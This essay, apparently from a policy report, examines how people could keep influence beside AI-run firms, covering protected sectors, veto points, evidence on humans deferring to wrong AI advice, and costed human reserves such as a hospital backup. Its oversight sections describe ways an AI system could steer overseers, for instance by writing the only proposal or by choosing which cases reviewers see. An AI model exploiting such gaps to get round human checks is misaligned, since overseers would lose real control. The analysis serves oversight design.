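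Size gave sectors less protection than supporters of large shielded sectors might hope. A sector's shrinking share can make it easier to abolish, as in China, where central planning ended almost unnoticed. Carvalho expects the same of today's regulated economy, which he thinks could gradually shrink beside a lightly regulated AI sector without much political opposition. But England's monasteries owned a large part of the country's land when Henry VIII closed them, and he closed them for their wealth.

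### Where the comparisons fail

The people who drew these boundaries usually needed something from the people inside them. South African mine owners needed workers, which gave the owners a reason to keep the reserves poor but also gave the workers a way to fight back. AI-run firms would not need human workers, so people in a human-run sector would be safer from forced labour than people in the homelands were, but they would have less leverage over the outside economy.

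If AI-run firms need land and electricity, the history of allotment is a bad sign for the protected sector. If cheap energy and better technology reduce that need, the sector may survive because nobody wants its resources.

Rulers have also cared about loyalty. Henry VIII had reason to fear monks who obeyed the pope. A government that ran its offices and police with AI would have less reason to fear disloyal nurses, so it would be less likely to attack their hospital but also less likely to bargain with them.

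Many people who left earlier protected sectors found a place in the wider economy. By the end of 2004, private firms in Chinese cities employed about 55 million people, while traditional state firms employed fewer than 30 million. Most former monks received pensions, and many became parish priests. Most Native Americans now live outside reservations. If AI does most of the work elsewhere, people who lose their place in a shielded sector may find no other work, so ending the shield would harm them more than it harmed these groups. While the shield lasted, the lack of alternatives would make the sector more stable, because its staff wouldn't leave for better jobs and would have strong reasons to defend it.

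How well people in a protected sector could defend it depends on their political rights, and the precedents are probably too pessimistic about this. Apart from the abbots in the House of Lords, hardly anyone in the earlier enclaves had a say in the body that set the boundary. Congress didn't make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, black South Africans couldn't vote in national elections on equal terms until 1994, and Chinese workers had no competitive elections. In a democracy, people in a human-run sector could vote, and most voters might work in it or have relatives who did.

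India is a better test of what voters can protect. From 1967 its government reserved certain products for small manufacturers, and the list grew to more than 800 entries. Governments shortened it from the late 1990s and removed the last 20 products in 2015. Millions of small producers and their families could vote, and the policy lasted 48 years, longer than any of the union contracts. But large foreign companies could eventually export the same goods to India while large Indian firms still couldn't make them, which made the policy harder to defend.

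The enclaves also had allies outside, because humans ran the stronger societies. American officials campaigned to end allotment, and foreign governments imposed sanctions on South Africa. An AI-run economy could contain such allies too if its owners and politicians still made their own decisions. If they had handed most decisions to AI systems, the sector would have fewer people to persuade, and a recovery like that of the tribes would be less likely.

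The choice of cases also matters, because historians write more about enclaves that ended dramatically than about those that quietly continued. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and now number more than 400,000. They set their own rules about machines, own their farms and workshops, and have won exemptions from some laws on schooling and social security. They still trade with their neighbours and rely on American courts to protect their land. Their success shows that a small group can keep control of its own way of life beside a much richer economy, though it has given them very little control over the country around them.

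## Controlling decisions without running the economy: human veto points

AI-run firms could produce nearly everything while people kept control of a few decisions that bind everyone, such as which laws to pass, when to use force, how to spend public money and how much computing capacity to build. The Amish have the opposite arrangement, since they run their own farms and workshops but have almost no say over the country around them. Courts and legislatures cost little and have no cheaper rivals inside their own country, so keeping them under human control avoids most of the pressure that growth, prices and suppliers put on a large human-run sector. Success depends on whether people could still refuse something that AI-run firms, or their own government, badly wanted.

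### Veto players

A veto point is a place in a process where a person or body can stop a decision without being overruled. The standard theory of veto points in politics comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement a country needs to change the status quo. The United States has several, including the president and both houses of Congress. Britain has only one by his count, because a single party usually governs alone. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each group becomes more united internally.

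Tsebelis (2002) notes in *Veto Players* that a veto preserves whatever happens by default, which is usually the status quo. If AI-run firms may do anything the law doesn't forbid, a human veto over new laws won't restrain them. It may even help them, since a single veto player who sides with them can block a regulation. People can restrain the firms only where the firms need human consent before acting.

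| Decision | What would need human consent | What happens if people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A new statute | The old law stays in force |
| Force | An attack | No attack, which is dangerous only if an enemy is already attacking |
| Public money | The yearly budget | Last year's budget continues, or services stop |
| Compute | A new data centre | Existing data centres keep running |

Countries differ in what happens to public spending when the legislature passes no budget. Spain ran on its 2023 budget through 2024 and 2025 because its parliament passed no new one. In the United States, a similar failure shut much of the federal government for 43 days in late 2025. Spanish legislators could therefore refuse a budget with much less disruption than American ones.

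The person who makes a proposal often has more power than the person who can refuse it. Suppose a country must decide how much electricity to reserve for AI-run firms, on a scale from 0 to 10. It now reserves 2, the legislators would like 5, and the firms want as much as possible. If an AI system working for the firms writes the only proposal, the legislators will accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is. The system can propose 7.9 and leave them barely better off than if they had refused. If the legislators write the proposal, they can offer 5, and the firms will accept because it beats 2. People who hold a veto therefore also need to write some of the proposals, or at least be able to amend them.

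Vetoes can also block changes that people need. In Poland-Lithuania, any member of parliament could end the session and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid members to do this, and the country struggled for a century to reform its army and taxes before its neighbours partitioned it between 1772 and 1795. Tsebelis doesn't judge whether having many veto players is good or bad, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. In an economy that AI was changing quickly, people would sometimes need to pass laws fast, so a few strong vetoes would probably serve them better than many.

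Some shareholders have influence that far exceeds their economic stake. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) explains that Mark Zuckerberg's shares mostly carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of shares without votes. Zuckerberg can sell some of these, worth a tenth of his stake, and keep his majority. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) observes that founders have used extra votes to fund long bets that paid off, but that such votes have also entrenched failure.

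Zuckerberg's majority also lets him choose the whole board, so it is more than a veto. A golden share, which gives its owner the right to block certain decisions and little else, is closer to a pure veto. The US government received one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary objected. The government had no share of the profits, but it could change the decision because courts enforce such agreements.

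### What makes a veto real

A right to refuse can mean very little in practice. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, supervisors need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. *From model failure to system harm* similarly cites recent medical research arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough without knowledge, room to think, authority to decide and a real chance to intervene. For a whole society, people must also be able to live with the consequences of refusing, and they must not depend on the party they are checking.

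Authority means that nobody can bypass the person who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and a third official carried out the order the same evening. Public anger then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. The refusals succeeded only because many people outside the government supported them. If AI systems could carry out every order, a president wouldn't need to find a willing official.

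People would get much of their information about an AI-run economy from AI, which is a problem for officials who must judge its decisions. An official could ask a second AI system to check the first, but the two may share the same faults. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies account for 88% of firms' use of language models through programming interfaces. Officials may also lose the skills they need to judge for themselves. In an experiment described by Chin and colleagues, people who had practised fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the problems after the researchers withdrew it, while people who had never had one solved 73%.

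Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer reported five American missiles on their way. Fujimoto and Benz recount that he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellite warning. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he knew enough about the system to doubt it. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI-run military would leave room for such disobedience, and whether anyone should build a system too dangerous to allow it.

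A veto that meets every other condition can still fail if the consequences of refusing are too severe. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion plan to rescue the banks. Share prices fell by about 7% that day, and the House passed a revised plan four days later. Its members had the authority to refuse and knew what they were voting on, but decided they couldn't accept the consequences of refusing. A country that relied on AI-run firms for food and power would find it hard to refuse them anything important. Human-run services that could take over the essentials would make it easier to refuse.

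A review is not independent when the party under review carries it out. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Dependence can also be less visible. Tsebelis compares institutions to shells because the outcomes they produce depend on who occupies them. A legislature whose members took all their opinions from the AI systems they were meant to restrain would keep its formal veto but rarely use it.

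### How many decisions people can check

Suppose a government employs 1,000 reviewers, who each spend ten minutes on a case and work on cases for six hours a day. Together they handle 36,000 cases a day. If AI systems make ten million decisions a day, people check 0.36% of them. Checking every decision would take about 278,000 reviewers, and ten times as many if the number of decisions grew tenfold. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, sees the same problem in the review of Gmail's automated decisions, where he says the human overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

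A random sample of 36,000 cases is enough to find common faults. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the reviewers would see about 360 errors a day and could order a correction. They would be much less likely to catch a rare disaster. If 100 of the ten million decisions were catastrophic, they would have about a 30% chance of seeing even one, and by then the AI system might already have acted.

The same 1,000 people could achieve far more by reviewing rules. If 200 sets of rules governed all ten million decisions, and the reviewers worked 250 days a year, they could spend 7,500 hours a year on each set. They could test it on invented cases, hear from the people it affects, and refuse to renew it. Budgets also limit the damage from decisions that nobody reads. An AI-run agency that can spend at most $1 million a day can't lose $1 billion in a week. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly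 recommends limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses in place of approval for every action.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for a human overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. A person over the loop can oversee millions of decisions but notices harm to individuals late. The book therefore recommends combining all three, with a person approving individual cases only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved. If the AI system decides which cases meet those criteria, it controls what the reviewers see, much as the writer of a proposal controls what legislators can vote on.

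Gatekeepers who can't keep up with AI-written material already restrict whole classes of it. Chin and colleagues report that a large online archive of scientific papers received so many low-quality submissions that in 2025 it began considering computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. This one decision stopped most of the low-quality submissions without requiring moderators to read faster. The rule also keeps out good papers that no journal or conference has yet accepted, and any veto over a class of actions similarly blocks some good ones.

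### Whether people overrule AI when it is wrong

Most existing safeguards still rely on a person reviewing individual cases. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that their plan for human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This would move the veto from the individual case to the decision to use the algorithm at all. Governments have mostly not followed his proposal. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector rules, from the White House's policy framework to state bills.

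Newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one where 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and doctors would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often. But *From model failure to system harm* cites a larger trial of 457 clinicians in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on didn't significantly protect them.

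People also follow AI on questions where it is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence. Those who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong. Effort alone doesn't solve the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents writing software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never ran the check that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they had caught the faults.

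Judges overrule algorithms more readily than the people in the other experiments. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports several studies in which judges often rejected the algorithm's advice. In one trial, judges who received a risk assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes in predicting new offences as judges who didn't receive it. One study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. So judges can refuse advice, but most don't do so at the right moments. They may defer less because they have training, secure jobs and the habit of explaining their decisions.

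The best results come from tasks people can check against a clear standard. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed court rulings against defendants who had failed to respond to a lawsuit. With AI help, they caught most of the AI's mistakes and matched or beat the AI alone on most of the legal requirements. Results also depend on what the AI shows people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true. Seeing the AI's verdict made them more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

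These experiments are an imperfect guide to vetoes over rules and budgets. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or has no data. Almost nobody has tested a committee that spends months on one rule, hears opposing experts and can ask for another draft. Such a committee would have more time and independent information than a radiologist with a queue of images, so it should resist bad advice better, but this is a guess. The evidence against relying on a person who approves single cases under time pressure is much stronger.

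Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machines. Awareness is a weak remedy for over-reliance, since experienced radiologists presumably already knew that software makes mistakes.

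### Nuclear weapons and data centres

The most important decision that governments have publicly promised to leave to people is the use of nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over this decision. The default is good, because nothing happens if nobody gives the order. But the promise isn't a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side complies. It also covers only the decision. An AI system could still produce the warning on which a leader acts, and warnings can be wrong, as one was in Petrov's case.

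Neither country gave up anything it wanted, so the promise is weak evidence that rivals can agree on human vetoes when that requires a sacrifice. Fujimoto and Benz give a reason it might last anyway. They suggest each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control, since a fully automated enemy could be more dangerous than a human one. A government that fears its rival's machines may therefore accept a human veto on its own side in exchange for one on the other.

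Some American towns have vetoed computing capacity, for example when voters rejected data centres in November 2026. These voters met the conditions for a real veto unusually well. They had legal authority and time to decide, they didn't work for the developers, and a town that refuses a data centre mostly keeps what it already had. Data centres are also hard to hide and slow to build.

But a developer needs only one willing town. If it has 20 possible sites and each town independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is 88%. A single town is therefore not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, someone who must agree before anything changes. Refusals mostly affect where data centres are built, and reduce the total only when they are so common that sites run short. A national licence for large data centres would create a real veto over the growth of domestic compute,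 though firms could still build abroad.

### How long the House of Lords kept its veto

The British House of Lords shows how long a veto can outlast the wealth behind it. For most of the 19th century the Lords could reject any bill, and most of its members were landowners. Farming's share of national income fell from about a fifth in 1851 to about 6% in 1901, but landowners' incomes held up until cheap American grain arrived in the late 1870s. By the mid-1890s the price of wheat had more than halved, and farm rents had dropped by roughly a quarter.

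The Lords kept using its veto. In 1893 it rejected self-government for Ireland by 419 votes to 41, and in 1909 it rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. The Liberal government fought two elections over the issue in 1910, and King George V agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords if necessary. In August 1911 the Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. After that it could delay most bills for about two years but could not block them. The Lords had kept its veto for more than 30 years after landed incomes began to fall, and for 60 years after farming made up a fifth of the economy.

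Human veto-holders might not get 60 years. In the worked example, where AI-run firms grow 10% a year and the human-run sector grows 1%, the human-run sector's share falls from 20% to 6% in about 15 years. The Lords also admitted bankers, brewers and manufacturers, so its members stayed rich while land declined, and human veto-holders might have no similar way to stay rich. But the Lords was defending a small class against an elected majority, and a body that protected most people's interests would have much more public support.

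The House of Lords lost its veto after using it against a budget to protect its members' own money, at a time when someone else could change its membership. A government could remove a human veto in the same way, by appointing compliant reviewers until they outnumbered the others. The US Senate has kept its veto longer because its rules make this much harder. Wyoming has had as many senators as California since 1890, though California's economy is now more than 70 times as large. Wyoming has kept its equal vote because the constitution forbids taking it away without the state's consent, and because other Americans still obey the constitution.

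### Thirty per cent without a veto, or two per cent with several

Suppose people in one country run 30% of the economy, including most hospitals, schools and restaurants, but can't block any major decision. In another country, people run only 2% of the economy, including the legislature, the courts, the military command and an agency that licenses data centres.

| Event | People run 30% and hold no veto | People run 2% and hold several |
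|---|---|---|
| AI-run firms want a large part of the farmland | They can protest, or bid for the land | The legislature or licensing agency can refuse |
| Ministers want to use AI-run police against protesters | They can hide or look after the victims | A court or human commander can refuse |
| AI-run suppliers cut off the hospitals | Doctors can go on treating many patients | Courts can order supplies, if the suppliers obey |
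| People want a new kind of school | They can open one | They can pass a law and depend on AI-run firms to carry it out |

If influence means being able to change important outcomes against resistance, the country with vetoes has more of it in the first two cases. The country with the large sector has more in the other two, because its people can do things as well as stop them. In practice, some workers in that sector may also have informal vetoes. If the 30% includes the people who run the power grid, they can strike, and the comparison changes completely. The kinds of work in the sector matter more than whether it makes up 30% or 2% of the economy.

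A small group of veto-holders is easier to corrupt than a large one. If five of nine judges can approve a compute expansion, an AI-run firm that would earn billions from it needs to bribe or frighten only five people. Juries reduce this risk because courts choose them by lot for a single case, so nobody knows far in advance whom to bribe. A licensing agency could submit its largest decisions to a similar panel, though the panelists would know less than professionals and rely more on whoever briefed them.

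Even if Trammell is right that human judges and jurors are transitional, competition would erode some vetoes faster than others. A country would have more reason to drop a veto that delays its air defences by three minutes, which could lose it a war, than one that delays a pension law by three months, which does little harm.

Each of these vetoes also needs someone to enforce it. When the Lords lost the vote in 1911, its members accepted the result, and British officials and soldiers would have obeyed the new law whatever the lords thought. If AI systems made up most of the police, army and civil service, a court's refusal would work only if those systems obeyed the court rather than the minister who gave the order. The country where people run 2% of the economy would therefore need either AI that reliably respects human vetoes, or enough human police, soldiers and engineers to enforce a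 refusal without the AI's help.

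## What a human-run sector could realistically protect

A country can enforce a court's refusal without AI only if it keeps enough human police, soldiers and engineers who can still do the work. It also needs enough capable doctors to step in if AI-run clinics closed, and enough capable auditors to check what AI systems report. A human-run sector that makes up a few per cent of the economy couldn't restore most people's bargaining power, but it could protect five things that depend little on its share of output.

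The table roughly estimates what each would take. No country has yet built such a reserve against AI, so the estimates are based on older technologies and a few recent cases.

| What it protects | Smallest size that could work | What it must own | How often people must practise | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | About 100 experts in a specialty, and a steady intake of trainees | Cases to work on, and equipment that runs without AI | Every month | New staff have never done the work unaided |
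| Basic services | Enough for urgent needs, for about four months | Buildings, stocks, records and power | Some staff every day, everyone in a yearly drill | It meets its target on paper but not in a drill |
| Refusal of unlawful orders | Several people at steps that an order can't skip | Control of weapons, keys and communications | Every year | The order would go through with their posts empty |
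| Independent information | A few auditors for each AI system, in more than one institution | Raw data and computers | All the time | Its figures come from the body it checks |
| Ways of life | A community that can train its own successors | Land and tools | Every day | Children stop learning them |

### Keeping skills alive

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each doctor had done more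 than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

Several things other than AI could explain the drop, and the number of cancers and advanced adenomas found did not fall significantly. The patients in the two periods differed, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell most at centres that had started with high rates. Budzyń's team concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but chance could produce the same pattern, because unusually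 high rates tend to fall back toward the average.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but the gain didn't clearly last. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the difference.

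The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once AI is gone, and their figures support this for experienced doctors. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%, after adjustment for patient differences, while the Norwegian results are compatible with a lasting fall of up to 24%, though the two studies counted different growths. The evidence for beginners is weaker because three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

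Experienced doctors therefore probably change their habits more than they lose their skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends regular periods with the AI switched off and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń's team called their study hypothesis-generating.

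People who never learn the skill are a bigger danger to a reserve than experts who get rusty. One study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stopped changing after about 300 colonoscopies. Suppose a country wants 100 doctors who can do the examination without AI, and each works for 25 years. It has to train four a year, which takes 1,200 examinations a year. If every doctor also does 100 unaided examinations a year to stay in practice, the total is 11,200, or about 6% of the examinations in a country that does 200,000 a year. Nobody knows whether 100 a year is enough. In aviation, which has a similar problem, American pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

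The US Navy stopped practising a skill altogether and later revived it. Its officers used to find their position from the stars with a sextant. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the Naval Academy cut its full course in this in the late 1990s, and the fleet ended all training in 2006. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the academy said of the years without it, "there's no backup." The academy began teaching it again in 2015, mainly because of the threat of cyberattacks on satellite navigation.

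The Naval Academy's new course in celestial navigation is three hours of classroom teaching. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that nearly 600 students a year also see the method used on training cruises. That is enough to keep the method known, but probably not enough to prepare students to navigate a warship. Even a skilled navigator using the stars may be several miles off, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. The Coast Guard requires its largest ships to stay proficient, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants get more attention during yearly inventories than from the officers on watch. The Navy could restart the course after nine years because some serving officers had learned the old way, but after 40 years it would have had only the textbooks.

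### Basic services that work when AI doesn't

Sweden is trying to keep cash usable in case digital payments fail. *Payments Report 2026*, from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, found that 5% of people paid cash for their last purchase in a shop in 2025, down from 40% fifteen years earlier. About a third of those who had wanted to pay cash had met a shop that refused it. Cash can fail as a backup even if every household keeps some, because it also depends on shops that accept it, banks that take it back and vans that move it.

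Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash, with some exceptions, and banks have had to provide places to deposit it (Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*). The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, wanted the requirement to cover staffed petrol stations too. It advises every household to keep 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) per adult at home, enough for about a week's essentials, and to spend cash regularly to keep the system running (*New recommendations for public payment preparedness*, 2026). For around eight million adults, that comes to 8 billion kronor, a little over 0.1% of Sweden's yearly output.

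The Riksbank notes that Sweden's defence plans require the country to cope with a war in Europe for at least three months, which is much longer than a week. Households' cash therefore mostly gives banks and transport companies time to restore supplies. An agreement starting on 1 July 2026 should also let people buy food, medicine and fuel by card while the internet is down.

A reserve can meet its legal target and still fail, as happened with access to cash in Sweden. Swedish law requires that 99.7% of the population have a place to withdraw cash within 25 km of home. In the summer of 2025, Bankomat, which runs most cash machines, took over its own cash transport, and at times up to 30% of its machines were out of service. Sweden still met the target, largely because officials counted tills in ICA supermarkets, which made up 41% of withdrawal points by December. Customers of only two banks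 can withdraw cash there, and only if the till has enough (Riksbank). The central bank now wants to count a withdrawal point only if it can supply enough cash and is open to customers of more than a few banks (Riksbank).

Cash is useful because it shares few weaknesses with the system it would replace, not because humans run it. Machines count it, and two companies move nearly all of it. A hospital reserve could likewise use machines, as long as it did not depend on the AI-run services whose failure it is meant to cover.

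### Soldiers, police and officials who can disobey

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, which had the power to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how a colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace refused three times to let the troops' helicopters through, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. His refusals delayed the troops by about 40 minutes. Another colonel told his soldiers to wait on the far side of a bridge. By about 1 a.m., 190 members of parliament had reached the chamber, and they voted unanimously to end martial law.

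Many of the refusals were quiet. One brigade commander kept the live ammunition himself (The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025)). Some soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers ate instant noodles in a nearby shop instead (The Korea Times (2025)). The legal director of one army corps said the order was illegal, and the corps stayed in its barracks.

Other corps sent their troops. The authorities later dismissed the heads of four military commands on suspicion of helping to carry out the order, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. A commander allegedly beat a major who questioned his instructions and forced him onto a bus to the election commission (The Korea Times, 2024). The refusals also mattered because parliament was able to act during the delay they caused and Yoon accepted its vote. In 1952, another South Korean president ignored a similar vote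 (ICONnect).

Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) credits 40 years of holding officials to account for past abuses. Elsewhere, people have often obeyed far worse orders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews from the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to take part, and about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Browning estimates that 10–20% of those assigned to shoot eventually avoided it, but the others carried out the killing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and his army went without him.

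These cases suggest that the number of people whom a ruler can't replace in time matters much more than the size of the force. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten such people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65%. If AI replaces eight of them, the chance falls to 19%. People don't decide independently, because one refusal encourages others and one punishment deters them, so the outcome is more uncertain than these figures imply.

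Human soldiers can also overthrow a government, as South Korea's army did in 1961 and again after a coup in December 1979. Obedient AI would remove that danger if its orders came only from lawful authorities, but it would also obey an elected leader who was ending democracy. To make up for losing people who can refuse orders, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes AI that follows the law as well as its instructions, complete logs of how governments use it, and automatic alerts to oversight bodies. These safeguards could work better than human conscience, which failed at Józefów, but they depend on who trains the AI and who can alter it.

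A country could use both and keep people in control of steps such as releasing ammunition, opening airspace and approving arrests. Those people need to know when they may refuse. In June 2026, South Korea's defence ministry was considering rules that would let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them (Hwang 2026, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*). Regular exercises could include an unlawful order to see who questions it.

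### Information that rulers and AI firms don't control

In 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office, which then reported inflation of around 8% a year. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that the true rate was about 20%. The government fined private economists who published their own estimates, but it could not reach Cavallo because he worked in the United States.

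Software did most of Cavallo's work, so a small human staff can produce independent information if they decide what to measure, have access to the raw data and don't fear the government. An auditor who receives only a summary from the AI system under audit doesn't meet these conditions.

A human check on an AI system can also be small, because the chance of catching an error depends more on the size of the random sample than on the total number of cases. If the system handles 1% of its cases wrongly, 300 randomly chosen files have a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether there are 100,000 cases or 100 million. Two auditors each reading one file a day could finish in about eight months. But the auditors have to choose the files themselves, and recognising errors again requires practice without AI. Journalists and whistleblowers are more likely to find the rare or hidden errors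 that a sample misses.

More than one institution should do the checking, since a government can capture a single office, as Argentina's government did. Courts, auditors, statisticians and newspapers protect each other best if they have separate budgets and use AI from different suppliers.

### Ways of life valued for themselves

Some people will want to farm, build or teach by hand even if it gives them no influence. Japan's Ise Shrine shows how a craft can last. Carpenters rebuild its main buildings about every 20 years, most recently in 2013, so each generation learns from the one before. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years, but it resumed in the 1580s, presumably because other carpenters in Japan had kept building in wood.

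A way of life needs a community that can pass it on, but the community can be small. Amish church districts usually have a few dozen families, though they rely on other districts for marriages, trade and help. The community must own its land and tools, or have rights that nobody can buy out. Subsidies can help, but they can also turn a working village into a performance for visitors. UNESCO classes a language as "definitely endangered" when children no longer learn it at home as their mother tongue, and the same test would work for most crafts.

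### A hospital reserve for ten million people

Suppose a country has ten million people, an output of $600 billion a year and a health budget of $60 billion. AI-run clinics provide most of its care. The government wants human staff to be able to take over emergencies, births and other urgent treatment for 120 days.

The planned reserve has 10,000 beds, one for every 1,000 people, which is about half as many as Sweden has now. It needs 3,750 people on duty at any moment: one nurse for every five beds, one doctor for every 20, and 1,250 technicians, pharmacists, porters and clerks. If they work 42-hour weeks, it takes four people to fill each post around the clock, so the reserve needs 15,000 people. A third of them work full time in human-run hospitals that stay open every day and have about 2,700 beds. The rest do other things and practise there for 30 days a year.

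| Item | Yearly cost | Earlier finding behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 full-time staff at $100,000 each | $500 million | Trainees need real patients and experts to learn from |
| 10,000 reservists at $20,000 each | $200 million | Job guarantees let printers' posts disappear as people left, so the law must fix the number of posts |
| Drugs, blood supplies and fuel for 120 days | $200 million | Ireland's health service needed more than four months to recover from a cyberattack |
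| Buildings, laboratories, generators and paper records | $250 million | London hospitals couldn't match blood normally after an attack on an outside laboratory |
| Drills | $50 million | Sweden met its cash target while many machines were out of service |

The total is $1.2 billion a year, which is 2% of the health budget and 0.2% of national output. If the economy grew fivefold and pay kept up, the reserve would cost about 0.13% of output, because stocks and buildings wouldn't need to cost more. A $30 billion endowment, or 5% of one year's output, could cover the initial annual cost if it earned 4% a year. The reserve's share of the health budget is a misleading measure over time, because if AI made ordinary care ten times cheaper, the same reserve would take up 20% of that budget even though it was no less affordable.

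Some important choices cost little. The reserve keeps four months' wages in cash or an equally independent account, because American hospitals ran short of money when a payment company's systems went down in 2024. It has a right to electricity and can't sell that right. Workloads are light enough for staff to follow the ban on AI, since overworked reviewers at a machine learning conference broke a similar ban. The reserve hires about 500 people a year to replace those who leave after 30-year careers.

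Twice a year, an outside inspector picks a region without warning and asks the reserve to run the region's urgent care for 48 hours without AI-run services. AI-run clinics stay on standby in case a patient is in danger. The inspector publishes how many beds opened within a day, how long blood tests took and how many reservists came. A region that fails must repeat the drill within three months.

The reserve is only temporary, so the government would also have to prepare replacements that could take over from AI-run suppliers within 120 days, or plan for a longer and much more expensive reserve.

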